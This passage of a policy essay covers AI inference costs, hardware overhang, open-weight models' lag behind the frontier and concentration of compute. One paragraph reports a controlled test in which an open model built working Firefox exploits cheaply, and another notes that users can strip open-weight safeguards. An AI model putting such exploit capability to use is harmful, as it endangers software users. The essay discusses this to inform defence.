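The last row reflects a gap in European law. Reasoning that a developer uses during training counts towards the AI Act's threshold, but the duties apply only once the developer puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve a model for months without outsiders knowing how capable it had become. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon.

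*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that if the first AGIs cost as much to run as o3, about $3,000 a task, Karnofsky's army of copies would be much less plausible. Gwern replied that the main use of an expensive model is to train the next one. If a model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, its developer has a reason to keep it private and keep training better models that cost 100 times, then ten times, and finally no more than the usual amount.

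Other readers asked where the training signal would come from. A game of Go has a winner and a program can pass its tests, but there is no such simple check for whether an essay or a business strategy is good. Without a reliable check, longer reasoning may produce worse training data. Ord is also more cautious in his October version than in his February one. He points out that no laboratory had yet been seen to repeat AlphaGo Zero's success with language models, which "should give pause regarding its usefulness".

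Later evidence supports Gwern's view on cost. The price of matching o3 on ARC-AGI fell about 250-fold in a year, and successful runs on METR's software tasks cost a few per cent of what it costs to pay people for the same work. The cost of reasoning has therefore done little so far to delay a large AI workforce in software. The delay could be longer in fields where answers are hard to check.

### Hardware overhang

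The number of copies at launch also depends on whether software or hardware is holding AI back. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast that several well-known researchers had made in different forms. It held that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reports their conclusion that an early transition to advanced AI is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

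Computing power keeps accumulating while people wait for the software, and forecasters call this stock a *hardware overhang*. Suppose the hardware for one human-level copy costs $1 billion today and its price halves every two years. If the software already exists, $1 billion buys one copy now, two copies in two years and 32 in ten, so governments and employers can watch the number grow. If the software arrives only after 30 years, the hardware for a copy costs about $30,000, and $1 billion buys 33,000 copies immediately.

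There is little idle hardware in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% during the year. The number of copies could still rise abruptly, because the owner of a new model can run it on chips taken from training or from less valuable work, such as choosing which posts people see on social media. A method that cut the compute per copy tenfold would also let the same chips run ten times as many copies within days.

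### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including those already ahead, can train a better model with the same money.

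Suppose a model able to find serious flaws in banking software costs $1 billion to train. A leading laboratory can afford that, but a start-up has only $10 million. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, the start-up can train such a model after a little over three years. It will then have a dangerous ability but still be behind the laboratory, which can by then use $1 billion to train a model that would originally have cost $100 billion.

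Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will tend to discover new abilities first. They therefore want those investors to test their models for dangers and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become widely available. The time governments have to prepare depends on how quickly others develop models with those abilities.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

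Open-weight models usually catch up with the best closed models within months, because several well-funded companies train them and give them away. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had been an average of four months behind on its general index of ability, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

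For hacking, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier matters mainly because it limits how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

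A model with free weights still costs money to run. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes. Renting those chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $88 an hour. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a small company or a criminal gang easily could, and the same chips can serve many requests at once.

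Low prices have attracted some American businesses to Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. A company that builds its payment software around such a model saves money on every task but may have to pay a lot to replace the model if the government later bans it.

Closed models still earn a premium. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. For customers, the access and performance effects mean that they can buy last year's abilities cheaply but have to pay the leading companies for the newest ones.

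### Concentrated power and widespread misuse

If the best AI is expensive to run, its benefits go mainly to organisations that are already wealthy. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could "deepen and compound incumbents' advantages". A bank that can pay for 10,000 of the best agents might improve its services faster than a small rival that can pay for ten, and use the profits to buy more. Scarce chips strengthen this effect. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages will raise the price of the most advanced abilities while ordinary users move to smaller, cheaper models.

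Cheap AI lets more people do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. At that price, someone without access to a leading laboratory's models could afford several attempts. Running costs, which Ord suggests would make open weights less dangerous, give little protection here because one successful attack can be copied many times.

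Lower prices spread the ability to misuse AI more reliably than they spread power. Suppose the compute needed for each task falls tenfold. An attack that cost $1,000 now costs $100, so many more people can afford it. A company with a million chips can run ten times as many agents as before, but so can a company with ten chips, and the first can still run 100,000 times as many as the second. The small company can now do work it could not afford before, but its position has not improved in a contest decided by the number of agents.

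Who owns the chips therefore matters more for that kind of power than the price of a task. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute. In its illustrative scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, and if their compute keeps growing 33% faster than the world's total, their share would reach about 80% within five years. Ownership is also uneven between countries, with about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

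Keeping AI expensive would be a poor defence against misuse, since it would not stop rich attackers and would leave the largest companies and states with even less competition. A better defence is for software companies with early access to a leading closed model to find and repair flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up and attackers can find them cheaply. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 derived its attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users, so faster updates would have protected those users whatever the model cost to run.
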